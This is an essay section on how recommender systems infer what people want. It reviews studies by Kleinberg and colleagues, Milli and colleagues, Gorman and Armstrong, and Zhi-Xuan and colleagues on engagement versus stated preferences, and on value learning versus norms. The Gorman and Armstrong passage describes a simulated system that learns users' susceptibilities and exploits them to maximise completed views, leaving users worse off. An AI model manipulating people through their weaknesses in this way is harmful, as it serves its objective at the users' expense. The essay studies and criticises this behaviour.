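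### What people click on and what they say they want

Online platforms face conflicting preferences because they mostly infer what people want from their clicks and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

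In their model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one post after another. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each post is worth v to the reflective self on average until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. The time spent on a post would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average

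session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the posts that the reflective self wants to see, and the terms with p cover the posts that the user then keeps viewing on impulse. The reflective self can foresee both, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The platform can't observe the user's benefit, so it tries to lengthen sessions by making its posts more and more tempting.

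| Chance that a post tempts the impulsive self | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 posts | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 posts | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 posts | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 posts | 0 |
| 9/10 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

If a platform measures only engagement, every change down to the fourth row looks like an improvement. After that, the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when temptation is the only thing a platform can vary, the level of temptation that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

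Longer sessions can also be good for users. If the platform had kept p at 0 and made its posts interesting for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, the average session would also have grown to 14 posts, but the net benefit would have been 7 instead of 1. A platform that looks only at session lengths can't distinguish these cases, even if its operators want to make people happy.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model doesn't show that platforms should serve those preferences. That assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously right for the man who likes romances, since his reflective self may be the one that worries about what his friends think.

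The impulsive self's preferences aren't necessarily implicit preferences in Cunningham and de Quidt's sense, because a user can click on something impulsively whether or not it differs from the alternatives in several ways. Designers still face the same decision about which evidence to follow, and researchers have measured how far clicks and stated wishes diverge.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then said whether they wanted to see other tweets like each one.

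Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm also selected tweets with more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

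Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

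A reflective answer can therefore be as biased as an impulsive click. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated wishes did. People may be embarrassed to favour their own race, but many see nothing wrong with favouring their own party. That would explain why asking people what they want reduces racial bias but not partisan bias.

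The participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own. This tie-break used a standard that came from neither clicks nor stated wishes, but it applied only where the stated wishes ranked tweets equally. The result is suggestive at best, because the study used about 20 tweets per person and a platform has far more to choose from.

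Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) ran a longer test of a similar idea. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, they compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. People saw less toxic content in this feed and enjoyed the platform as much, so at least here, departing from what maximises engagement didn't reduce users' enjoyment.

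### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

A system that can separate people's values from their weaknesses can also exploit the weaknesses. For example, a recruiter who wanted the hiring manager to choose the man with the MBA could present that man beside the woman with the PhD, and never beside the woman with the MBA.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an algorithm is more dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities than when it has learned their values. An algorithm that has learned only people's values has to offer them something they value to achieve its objective, while one that has learned only their irrationalities can achieve it without giving them anything.

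They simulated a system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe how well a video matches what the user enjoys, and five more describe how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match the user's susceptibilities. The probability that the user finishes the video is

exp(−d² − t²)

where d is the video's distance from the user's preferences and t is its distance from the user's susceptibilities. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100d², which doesn't depend on the tricks at all. It is negative when the user would have been better off doing something else.

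In the simulation, a system that knew everything about the users and maximised completed views got them to finish 77% of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4 per video. A system that picked whatever users would enjoy most got them to finish only 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. A hypothetical video with d² = 0.124 and t² = 0.137 would match the first system's averages, and one with d² = 0.07 and t² = 0.7 would match the second's.

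The best reply is that the harm came from the system's goal. The system that left users better off also had full information about them, and it helped them because its designers had programmed it to pick what users would enjoy. Limiting a system's initial information offered little protection. A system that started with only the users' preferences did less harm at first, but it learned their susceptibilities from what they watched, and its results also drifted towards −2.4. Kleinberg and colleagues' platform shows the opposite danger, since it was designed to benefit its users but harmed them because it lacked information about their impulses.

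Gorman and Armstrong want systems to learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and using them to infer values from behaviour. Their reason is that developers rarely get a system's goal right at the first attempt, and a system that already understands people's weaknesses can do a lot of harm before the goal is corrected. Learning values directly is hard when behaviour is most of the evidence, and they accept that it would take many assumptions about what people value.

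A more practical precaution is to restrict what a system may do with its knowledge. The manager's company could use an estimate of his implicit preference to audit his past decisions, but withhold it from any software that selects which candidates he sees together. This would help catch the bias without giving anyone a tool for steering him.

### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that asking which preference to serve is the wrong place to start. They criticise the assumption that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as it can. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which they can't always weigh on a common scale, and that it is unclear what satisfying someone's preferences means when those preferences conflict across contexts.

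They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A hiring assistant would then follow norms of fair hiring. It wouldn't need to resolve the manager's conflict, because neither his explicit nor his implicit preference would be a reason to shortlist anybody. This fits the hiring and welfare cases well, since in both the chooser decides about other people on an organisation's behalf.

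Norms are a less reliable guide when a choice mainly affects the chooser. Social pressure also affects which norms people agree on, and some norms are the reason a harmless taste is embarrassing. If the man's friends helped write the standards for his film recommendations, they might well leave out the romances. Negotiation can also reproduce the conflict it is supposed to avoid. A committee might endorse equal treatment when asked about it directly, then approve a complicated set of criteria that happens to favour men.

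Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that good standards would protect people from this sort of interference, and that a personal assistant should be held to the standard of a good assistant. But a good assistant has to know what the person enjoys. To recommend films to this man, it would have to find out that he likes romances, which his direct choices would never reveal.
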